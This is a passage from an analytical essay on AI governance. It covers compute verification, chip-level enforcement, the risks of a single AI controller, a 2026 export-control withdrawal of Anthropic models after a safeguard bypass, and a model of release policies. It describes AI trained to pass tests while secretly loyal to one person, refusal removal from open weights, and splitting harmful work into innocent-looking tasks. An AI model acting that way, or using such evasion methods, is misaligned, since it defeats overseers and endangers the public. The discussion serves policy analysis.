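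Whether inspectors can find a secret data centre depends on its size, which Koopmanschap and Barten measure in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. A data centre with 10,000 units draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building, so satellites can usually spot it. With 1,000 units, it can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. With 100, it fits in a shipping container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government that tried might be able to hide 10,000 units, or with difficulty even 100,000. But the estimate for satellites relies on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

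### Checking the training runs

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what people use them for. They can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If they still have doubts, they can cut power to the chips.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. They would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, they would take roughly two to five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small private cluster would be a poor way to get around the ban. But they would reach 10^22 in one to three weeks, so their owner could easily skip approval without anyone noticing. The ban is strict enough to rule out training another model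 on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

People might also evade the ban by connecting many small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers preventing this by limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data. But the limit would be less effective if new training methods needed less communication, or if developers spent most of their computing power on running a model to produce training material and only a little on adjusting its weights.

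### Chips that enforce the rules

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips could enforce the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor" that handles everything going in and out. The processor could count the chip's operations and sign the total. A developer could then combine the totals from all its chips to prove that a training run had stayed under the limit, without revealing anything else about the model.

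The processor could also block the chip from working without a valid licence, or require several governments to approve a large training run. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The processor might need an update every three months to keep the chip running, so a stolen chip would soon be useless. The processor could check the chip's location by timing signals. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a known station within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of it.

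Rival governments would have to trust these devices, and each would suspect the other of adding a hidden way to bypass the controls. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the governments could design the device together and publish the design. Alternatively, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would work only if both processors agreed.

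Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one sabotaged device if 1,000 were sabotaged, but only about a 10% chance if 100 were. Sampling should deter someone who needs thousands of compromised chips to train a model in secret. It would be less useful against someone who wants to steal a finished model, because breaking into one device might be enough.

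Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this would work, but expect early versions to be less secure. They also expect it to govern only the most advanced AI. Inspectors would still need to find and monitor the millions of chips already in use, which don't have these devices.

### A limit that keeps falling

Any limit on computing power has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today and that only ten projects have that many. If the computing power needed halves every year, 98 will be enough in ten years. It might fall faster, since Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year.

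| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed if the requirement halves each year | H100-equivalents needed if it falls to a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 6,250 | 1,200 |
| 6 | 1,600 | 140 |
| 8 | 390 | 15 |
| 10 | 98 | 2 |

The requirement would drop below 10,000 H100-equivalents, where satellite detection becomes unreliable, in a little over three years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one. After ten years at the slower rate, inspectors would have to watch every site with about 100 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world already has 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that draw at least as much power as such a site. After ten years at the faster rate, an enthusiast could have enough computing power at home. Newer chips are also more powerful than an H100, so the actual machines would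 be even smaller.

The rates could change, and nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. The strictest sets the limit at 10^24 operations, and the two loosest set it at 10^27. If the computing power required halves every year, that thousandfold difference equals ten years of progress.

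Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods, to keep the computing needed for training from falling. They argue that one invention can undo years of planning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so monitoring researchers may not be enough. If the research continued, the controller would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if possible.

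### Models already in circulation

Limits on training don't affect models that people have already downloaded. A machine with eight data-centre accelerators can run Kimi K3, which is close to the size that Scher and colleagues would let people own without monitoring. A controller could order websites to stop distributing the model and cloud companies to stop hosting it. Those orders would stop most casual users, but not someone with a private copy and a suitable machine.

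Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 operations, but removing a model's trained refusals takes far less than that. They warn that if a model that could cause a catastrophe already existed, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would be much more intrusive. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as good at virology as an expert. The ban would help only if governments agreed on it before anyone published such a model.

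A halt to development would also limit defenders, who can normally use newer and better models against attackers with old ones. Under a worldwide halt, the best legal models would remain only months ahead of the copies already in circulation. A controller that kept developing its own AI could increase that lead, but it would also become far more powerful than everyone else.

### Getting there

The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues for taking control early, because enforcement becomes more intrusive and less effective as AI spreads. It predicts that the American and Chinese governments will take over whichever laboratories first build superintelligence, then deny comparable AI to everyone else. But the dangers are easiest to doubt early on. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to only limited cuts to their weapons in decades of talks,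 even though both accepted that nuclear war could destroy them. A disaster might persuade governments to act, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but a disaster involving AI might come too late.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures, and adding restrictions as political support grows. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

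A country could also break the agreement quickly, because it would still have its data centres. If all countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, one that changed its mind might need a decade to rebuild, which would give the others much more time to stop it. Scher and colleagues would leave the data centres in place so that people could keep using today's AI. They would rely on inspections to reveal cheating and on sanctions, or if necessary sabotage, to stop it.

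One superpower could instead impose control on everyone else. Bostrom notes that this would in theory be enough to prevent devastation, though he doesn't recommend it. It would require the least agreement but would be the most likely to start a war, since rivals would have reason to attack before they lost the ability to resist. Negotiation is safer but slow. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model kept halving every year, then after ten years of talks the new controller would have to find machines with about a thousandth of the computing power, and it could not recall the models published during those years.

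## The dangers of a single controller

A controller that could find hidden data centres and overrule nuclear-armed states would be more powerful than any government today. Premise 6 is that it would still be less dangerous than the distributed world it replaced. But a small group might seize the controller and use it to rule, perhaps permanently. Even a lawful controller could suddenly cut people off from AI they had come to depend on, and a well-meaning one could make a mistake that nobody outside it could notice.

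### Seizing power without followers

Anyone trying to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the ministries running, and these people can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for such cooperation once it outperforms people at most work, letting a very small group, perhaps a single person, seize power even in an established democracy.

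A head of state could do this by replacing soldiers and officials with AI that obeys nobody else. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to cooperate, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all 20 cooperate about 1% of the time. If obedient AI replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to 33%, and if it replaces all 20, nobody is left to refuse. Real commanders watch each other, and many will join a coup that seems to be winning, so 1% is probably too low, but each person the leader can do without still raises the chance.

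A leader who openly replaced an army with obedient machines would alarm people. Someone at an AI developer could avoid that alarm by training a model to behave normally in tests while secretly serving one person. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. Because AI now helps build its successors, a model with a hidden loyalty might also pass it on to later models without their developers knowing.

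Executives or officials could also keep the most capable AI for themselves. Its superhuman help in hacking, persuasion, planning and weapons design might give them a decisive advantage before anyone else knew how strong they had become.

A central controller makes all of this easier, though none of it requires one. The controller's job is to decide who may use the best AI, so a few people will have exclusive access from the start. If the whole government runs on the controller's model, a single hidden loyalty in that model affects every ministry and army unit. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that developers share their best models with several parties.

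Armies and police forces still consist mostly of people, so rulers still need people to obey them. But the danger could arrive well before AI has replaced everyone, because a leader needs only enough force to defeat those who still refuse. A world where many hold AI could also end up under one controller if one holder secretly built up its strength and defeated the rest, as Herd warns. Anyone who took power with AI would have to trust it completely, because no loyal human army would remain to restrain it if it turned out to have aims of its own.

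### Why a tyranny might not end

Totalitarian states, which try to control every part of their people's lives, killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether such a state could take over the world and last. In extracts he posted on the blog Econlib (2005), he observes that the main examples did not last long. Hitler's rule ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

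Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He thinks the main problem for a totalitarian state is succession, because the next leader may not believe in the system. The state could try to raise its future leaders in isolation, but it will fall behind freer countries unless its elite learns from the outside world, and that contact tends to destroy the elite's faith. Caplan therefore fears any technology that solves the succession problem. He also fears any movement towards world government, because a totalitarian world government would have no freer countries to fall behind.

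He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He acknowledged that this was a guess, and he made it long before today's AI. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he warned that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes may make this worse one more likely.

AI might solve the succession problem. A ruler could train it to enforce the same policies after the ruler's death, and copies of it would not age, retire or lose faith. A central controller would also remove outside competition by denying everyone else comparable AI. Internal resistance would be harder too, because the mass surveillance Bostrom imagined could find dissidents early, and machines could arrest them without relying on soldiers' loyalty.

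In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours considers a stable totalitarian regime hard to achieve. The regime would first have to dominate much of the world, either by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate outside competition and internal resistance, and prevent political and social change. But if a central controller already existed, a would-be tyrant would need to capture only that institution rather than conquer much of the world.

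Keeping power for a very long time is harder than these mechanisms may suggest. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year lasts 100 years on average, longer than the Soviet Union lasted, but it has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07%. To do that, AI would have to prevent nearly every cause of collapse, including quarrels among the rulers and faults in the AI itself. The case for worrying about a tyranny that lasts decades is therefore much stronger than the case for worrying about one that lasts for ever.

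One Econlib reader replied that world government might also be less prone to tyranny than Caplan thinks, because dictators usually justify their powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world federation wouldn't have. Another answered that politicians already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape them by moving abroad. People could still emigrate if a single body controlled only AI, but they would face the same AI rules everywhere.

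### The June 2026 order

In June 2026, the American government used an export rule to take two AI models away from everyone in the world, including Americans. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders of computer systems on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards against hacking.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The rule applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, though its older models stayed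 available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the department can impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without consulting the public. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The legal basis was uncertain. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the law didn't yet cover it. The department cited the risk that military intelligence services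 in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, yet its order applied to Canadians and Germans too. Mayer Brown reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws.

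The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and all eight models tested on the exploit could write it. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from this particular trick. But the results come from Anthropic, which wanted to offer Fable again, and the officials may have been worried about what else the trick would lead to.

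Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the government had tried to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to put similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking capabilities. The Stimson Center argues in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* that if safety measures can also give a government political leverage over companies, people should judge them by their effect on democracy as well as on technical grounds.

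The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the department let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but its new letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order began, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed the decision on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the public lost access to it.

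By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly blocks more ordinary programming requests. It also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and to tell officials about serious ways to bypass its safeguards. OpenAI had agreed, at the government's request, to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

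### What withdrawal does to the people who depend on AI

Companies that had built Fable into their work had to stop mid-task. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski add that customers usually had no remedy under their contracts, because the provider was obeying the law.

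In *The Anthropic episode*, the legal scholar Théodore Christakis does not think the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. It may have been a reasonable response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but in his view it was not aimed at allies. That matters for judging the government's motives, but a hospital that lost its monitoring software could be harmed as much by an order made in haste as by one made out of spite.

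The order also offers some support for central control. A government made a frontier model unavailable worldwide in one evening. If Fable had been able to help someone cause a catastrophe, that speed would have been very valuable, and no government could have withdrawn an open-weight model so quickly. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

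A true central controller could do far more harm by withdrawing access. In June, people could switch to an older Claude model, an OpenAI model or a Chinese one, and a company with money and lawyers could argue its case in public. If one party controlled all advanced AI, its customers would have no other supplier, and its own suppliers and critics would have to consider whether they could manage without access. The controller might never need to cut anyone off, because people who depend on AI for their income would be careful not to offend it.

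Fear of withdrawal could also make central control harder to keep. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Although the service was free, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own satellite systems. Countries that distrust an AI controller would have similar reasons to develop their own models or keep copies of open-weight ones. So arbitrary withdrawal weakens premise 5 as well as premise 6.

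### Mistakes that nobody else can see

Amazon, not Anthropic, found the weakness in Fable's safeguards, after Anthropic and others had tested them for thousands of hours. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. A central controller would face the same problem, so safety would depend on how quickly somebody noticed each failure.

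Suppose a controller's own testers miss a serious flaw 30% of the time. If three outside teams also look, and each independently misses half of such flaws, all four teams will miss the same flaw only about 4% of the time. A controller could invite outside testers, but they would need its permission and might lose access if they embarrassed it. A rival with its own model needs no permission and gains customers by exposing a fault.

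Rivals also provide a standard of comparison. Anthropic could argue that Amazon's trick gave attackers nothing new because OpenAI's and Moonshot's models could do the same things. If there were only one developer, nobody could tell whether a failing was unavoidable or due to carelessness. If an overly strict filter stopped doctors or programmers from doing useful work, they couldn't try a competing product to see what they were missing.

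A single set of safeguards is safer than many against weakest-link harms, where one failure anywhere is enough, but more dangerous when the harm comes from failures in systems everyone relies on. Suppose each developer's safeguards have a 2% chance of failing badly in any year. With a single controller, there is a 2% chance that everyone's safeguards fail. With ten developers whose safeguards fail independently, there is an 18% chance that at least one set fails, but almost no chance that all of them do. If one failure is enough for somebody to make a pathogen, the risk is about nine times as high with ten developers as with one. If the harm is that AI-run hospitals and power grids stop working, ten developers are safer, because most of the country would still have working systems and could help the rest.

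### Binding a party that commands the AI

Supporters of central control can reply that a controller doesn't have to be a dictator. Existing states also have enormous power, which they divide between governments, parliaments and courts. During the dispute over Fable, the company could openly criticise the government, and a customer could take it to court. Lawmakers could give a controller a narrow mandate, order regular audits, require several people to approve its most important decisions, and insist on AI that refuses unlawful orders.

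These checks look weaker if the controller commands AI that does most of the work of the state. A court can rule that an order is illegal, but somebody has to enforce the ruling. Today, officials and soldiers know they may face trial for obeying an illegal order, and many would refuse on principle. If AI has replaced them and obeys the controller, judges have nobody to enforce their rulings. Voters and taxpayers also lose some influence, because a government whose income comes from AI depends less on their work.

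AI that refused to help with a coup could serve as a check, as soldiers who are reluctant to take part can. Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against using AI for coups. But a controller that owns a model can retrain it to comply, just as people already remove refusals from open-weight models. The controller could also hide its purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, as the hackers who used Claude for espionage in 2025 did. For example, a leader could ask one AI for a review of disloyal officers, another for new postings and a third for a plan to guard parliament.

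Requiring an AI to obey the law isn't enough either, because a ruler may be able to change the law. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws on its own. An AI that served any legally appointed government would have kept serving Hitler's. A better rule might forbid an AI to help anyone escape elections or the courts, whatever the current law allowed. Somebody would still have to decide how the AI should apply the rule in a real emergency, and an AI that could overrule its government by mistake would also be dangerous.

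Auditors might catch a hidden loyalty or an attempt to retrain the AI. They would need to inspect the training process and the records of what the AI had done for different people, to see how separate tasks fitted together. Checking millions of AI workers this way would itself require AI. If the controller supplied that AI, it might have the same hidden loyalty as the systems it was inspecting. A reliable audit therefore seems to need a second developer with comparable AI, so the controller would no longer have a monopoly on building it.

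Requiring several keyholders to agree is the check most likely to survive if the AI is entirely obedient. Suppose a controller cannot use its largest data centres unless three of five keyholders agree. If each has a 10% chance of approving an abuse and they decide independently, the abuse goes ahead 0.9% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of approving a justified request, that request goes ahead 99% of the time, so the rule need not prevent legitimate use. But if one leader appoints all five and they always vote together, the abuse goes ahead 10% of the time.

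The keys also have to work against a controller that no longer wants to ask for permission. Petrie and colleagues proposed chips that could stop working unless they received an update every three months. These would give the keyholders real power if they lived in different countries and none could be forced to cooperate. The controller might still use its AI to break the locks, or seize the keys before the chips stopped working. A parliament would therefore have to set up such checks while it still had people and chips outside the controller's command. The same applies to the other checks, and each works better the more power remains outside the controller, so the safest controller has far less than total control.

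### Comparing the two risks

A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 39% chance of happening within 50 years, because the chance of avoiding it in all 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. This applies to both a man-made plague in a distributed world and a tyranny under a central controller. Which world is safer depends on the yearly chance of each disaster, how bad it would be, and how long it would last.

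Suppose a distributed world suffers a catastrophe once every 100 good years on average and takes 20 years to recover. It then spends about 17% of its time recovering. Suppose also that a central controller prevents all such catastrophes but sometimes becomes a tyranny, and that a year of tyranny is as bad as a year of recovery. If tyranny also begins once every 100 good years on average but lasts 1,000 years, the controlled world spends about 91% of its time under tyranny.

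The two worlds are equally good if the controlled world also has five good years for every bad one. The table shows how rare tyranny would have to be for that to happen.

| Average length of a tyranny | Yearly chance of tyranny at which the worlds are equally bad | Chance that tyranny begins within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1% | 39% |
| 50 years | 0.4% | 18% |
| 100 years | 0.2% | 10% |
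| 1,000 years | 0.02% | 1% |

A single controller could carry a substantial risk of tyranny and still be the better choice if tyrannies under AI would last about as long as the Soviet Union did. But if they would last a thousand years, even a 1% chance of tyranny over the next half-century would cancel the benefit.

Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance over a thousand years is about 0.005% a year, a quarter of the break-even rate for a thousand-year tyranny in the last row. On these numbers, a central controller would be worth having only if it raised the risk to less than four times his estimate. He regards world government as the main political route to lasting tyranny, so the increase might well be larger than that. But his estimate is a guess, and the 1% rate for catastrophes is invented.

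The calculation is too optimistic about both worlds, because it assumes that the controller prevents every catastrophe and that the distributed world never ends in tyranny. The comparison should instead depend on how much the controller changes each risk. A thousand-year tyranny causes 50 times as many bad years as a catastrophe with a 20-year recovery. If the controller cuts the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.3%, that benefit is cancelled out once it adds 0.7 ÷ 50 = 0.014 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a tyranny. If the tyrannies lasted only 100 years, it would have to add 0.14 points.

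Extinction is permanent, so its harm lasts at least as long as any tyranny's. If the main danger in a distributed world is a pathogen that kills everyone, even a small reduction in that danger could justify a larger risk of oppression. Alexander had this in mind in 2015 when he preferred a world ruled by Google to no world at all. Someone who expects AI to cause many deaths but not extinction should give much more weight to how long a tyranny would last.

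These yearly risks may also change over time. If better defences halved the yearly risk of catastrophe every ten years, starting from 1%, the chance of a catastrophe within 50 years would be 18%, compared with 39% if the risk stayed at 1%. The risk from a controller might fall as its institutions matured, or rise as AI replaced the officials who could refuse its orders. People in a distributed world could still choose central control later, but by then they would have copies of powerful models that nobody could recall. A controller could also hand out access later, if its leaders were willing.

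A temporary controller would have less time to go wrong. At a 1% yearly risk of tyranny, ten years of central control would carry a risk of just under 10%, and people could spend those years improving defences against pathogens and cyberattacks. That figure assumes the controller gives up its power on time. The controller would have strong reasons to find another emergency to justify staying, so others would need to keep enough independent power to make it leave.

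## Releasing, restricting and the choices between

Nobody chooses between a distributed world and a central controller in a single decision. In practice, a developer finishes a capable model and has to decide who may have it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares four options:

- Under controlled access, the developer offers the model only as a hosted service.
- In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights later.
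- With safeguarded open weights, the developer publishes at once, but leaves in trained refusals that a user would have to remove.
- With minimally restricted open weights, the developer publishes at once with few refusals or none.

A developer can begin with controlled access and publish later, but it cannot go the other way.

### Marginal risk

A new open model may help criminals without adding much danger if they already had something nearly as good. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues therefore propose judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines.

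Suppose a group of fraudsters succeeds 100 times a year with its present tools and would succeed 105 times with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is the five extra frauds a year, even if the fraudsters use it for all 105. To estimate marginal risk, Kapoor and colleagues propose that an assessor name the threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and only then look for evidence that open models make it worse. They also ask the assessor to consider how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, and to state every assumption. They compared past studies of misuse with this list and found that most had skipped some steps, which helped explain why researchers disagreed so much.

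When developers apply the test one release at a time, as Reflection did when it compared Beam with Kimi K3, they can miss how small increases in risk compound. A single figure for marginal risk also does not show who gains. An intelligence agency may gain nothing from a release that gives a lone criminal abilities he could not have got otherwise.

### Whom a restriction delays

Commey's model addresses this second problem by treating three groups separately. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised gangs, can get around a restriction by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign model. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, often don't have those options. Opportunistic attackers would misuse a public model but would struggle to find a substitute if it were restricted.

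If the developer withholds its model, adversaries and defenders each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that adversaries find one at a constant rate of *a* per year and defenders at a constant rate of *d*, so their average waits are 1/*a* and 1/*d* years. The chance of having found a substitute within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*at*) for adversaries and 1 − e^(−*dt*) for defenders.

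In the paper's baseline, *a* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.70, so adversaries wait an average of about 13 months for a substitute and defenders about 17. After a year, adversaries have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders a 50% chance, so a restriction meant to keep attackers out leaves them more likely than defenders to have one. Immediate publication would have put both at 100%, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

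The same holds over the long run. Commey adds up all the future time for which a group has a substitute, counting later years for less at a discount rate *r*. For adversaries the total is

*a* ÷ [*r*(*a* + *r*)]

and for defenders it is the same expression with *d* in place of *a*. It always rises with the rate, so restriction favours adversaries exactly when *a* is greater than *d*. With the paper's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders 1.90, an advantage of about two months.

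If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, the result reverses. With *a* at 0.2 and *d* at 1.5, publishing would add 82 points for adversaries after a year and only 22 for defenders, most of whom would have found a substitute anyway. But if the adversary is a state that already has an equivalent model, withholding one does not hinder it and may hurt defenders a lot.

None of this shows that publishing is better overall. Opportunistic attackers have almost no other way to get the capability, so a release gives them nearly all of it. A restriction may keep a dangerous tool from most of the people premise 3 is about, even if it does little against a state.

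### Whether defenders are ready in time

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose the selected defenders finish at a rate of *m* per year and the window lasts *T* years. The chance that they finish first is

*m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *a*)*T*))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat adversaries if the race had no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

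In the baseline, *m* is 2.5, so defenders need about five months on average. With a one-year window, the chance is 0.725 × 0.968, or about 0.70. If adversaries also need five months on average, *a* rises to 2.4 and the chance falls to about 0.51. The table gives results for other windows.

| Length of window | Adversaries need 13 months on average | Adversaries need 5 months | Adversaries need 5 months, defenders twice as fast |
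|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 36% | 57% |
| 6 months | 60% | 47% | 66% |
| 1 year | 70% | 51% | 68% |
| No limit | 72% | 51% | 68% |

Against the faster adversaries, a developer gains almost nothing by extending the window beyond a year, and much more by helping defenders work twice as fast. In a bleaker example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and so would an endless one.

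AISI found that open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. Five months is within that range, but the 51% doesn't necessarily apply to hacking, because AISI's lag is the time between the releases of two models, while *a* is when a particular group can first use something good enough for its purpose. A spy agency that steals the weights may have them within days, while a gang that waits for an open model may need months more after its release to get the hardware and learn to use it. The open model may also match the closed one on AISI's tests but fail at the one task the gang cares about.

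The odds also depend on whether adversaries face a fixed lag or find substitutes at a constant rate. At the constant rate that gives a five-month average, they have an 18% chance of finding a substitute in the first month. If they could do nothing until an open model appeared after exactly five months, defenders with a one-year window would finish first 65% of the time instead of 51%. Nobody has measured how long either side takes, and Commey lists both times among the quantities a developer would need to estimate before deciding.

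### Which option does best

Commey ranks the four options by assigning numbers to their benefits and harms. In the baseline, the defender-first window ranks slightly ahead of safeguarded open weights, with controlled access third and minimally restricted weights last. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but the model limits windows to two years, so Commey warns against reading that length as a recommendation.

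The paper then varies thirteen inputs together, in 2,048 combinations. All the inputs are illustrative rather than drawn from data. Safeguarded open weights do best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These figures show how much of the chosen range of assumptions favours each policy, not how likely each policy is to be right, and they change with the range. Controlled access does best in only 7.7% of cases when Commey narrows the ranges, but in 32.3% when he widens them, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

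The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. Controlled access comes out best 2.5% of the time in the quarter of cases where opportunistic misuse does the least harm, and 38.2% of the time in the quarter where it does the most. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes matters less, with controlled access coming out best 25.3% of the time when they are slowest relative to defenders and 12.9% when they are fastest. Safeguarded open weights gain most from the assumption that many independent defenders achieve more than a few selected ones.

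Safeguards on open weights do well even though Commey assumes that every sophisticated adversary removes them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders' work 13% less effective. Removable safeguards may still be worth having if most people who would misuse a model don't try to remove them.

The model represents catastrophe as a single expected cost of publishing something that nobody can take back. In the baseline, Commey sets this cost at 0.38 for safeguarded weights, in the model's own units. Doubling it would rank controlled access above immediate release, and quadrupling it would rank controlled access above the defender-first window too. The corresponding cost for controlled access, which would cover abuse of power by whoever controls the AI, starts at zero. People who disagree about premises 3 and 6 would choose very different values for these two costs,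 and the model can't be used to settle who is right.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic opened a defender-first window for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic never planned to publish the weights, but it intended to end the window by offering the public hosted access once it had strong enough safeguards.

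Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly 3 to 13) at writing code that exploits a known flaw. Its advantage at finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but those organisations had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already searched it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

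This division suits a defender-first window fairly well. The withheld model was furthest ahead at exploiting flaws, which attackers have to do. Defenders mostly have to find and fix flaws, so those without access to the withheld model could do much of the searching with public models.

By late May, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic had also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been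 fixed and that Anthropic expected people to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail.

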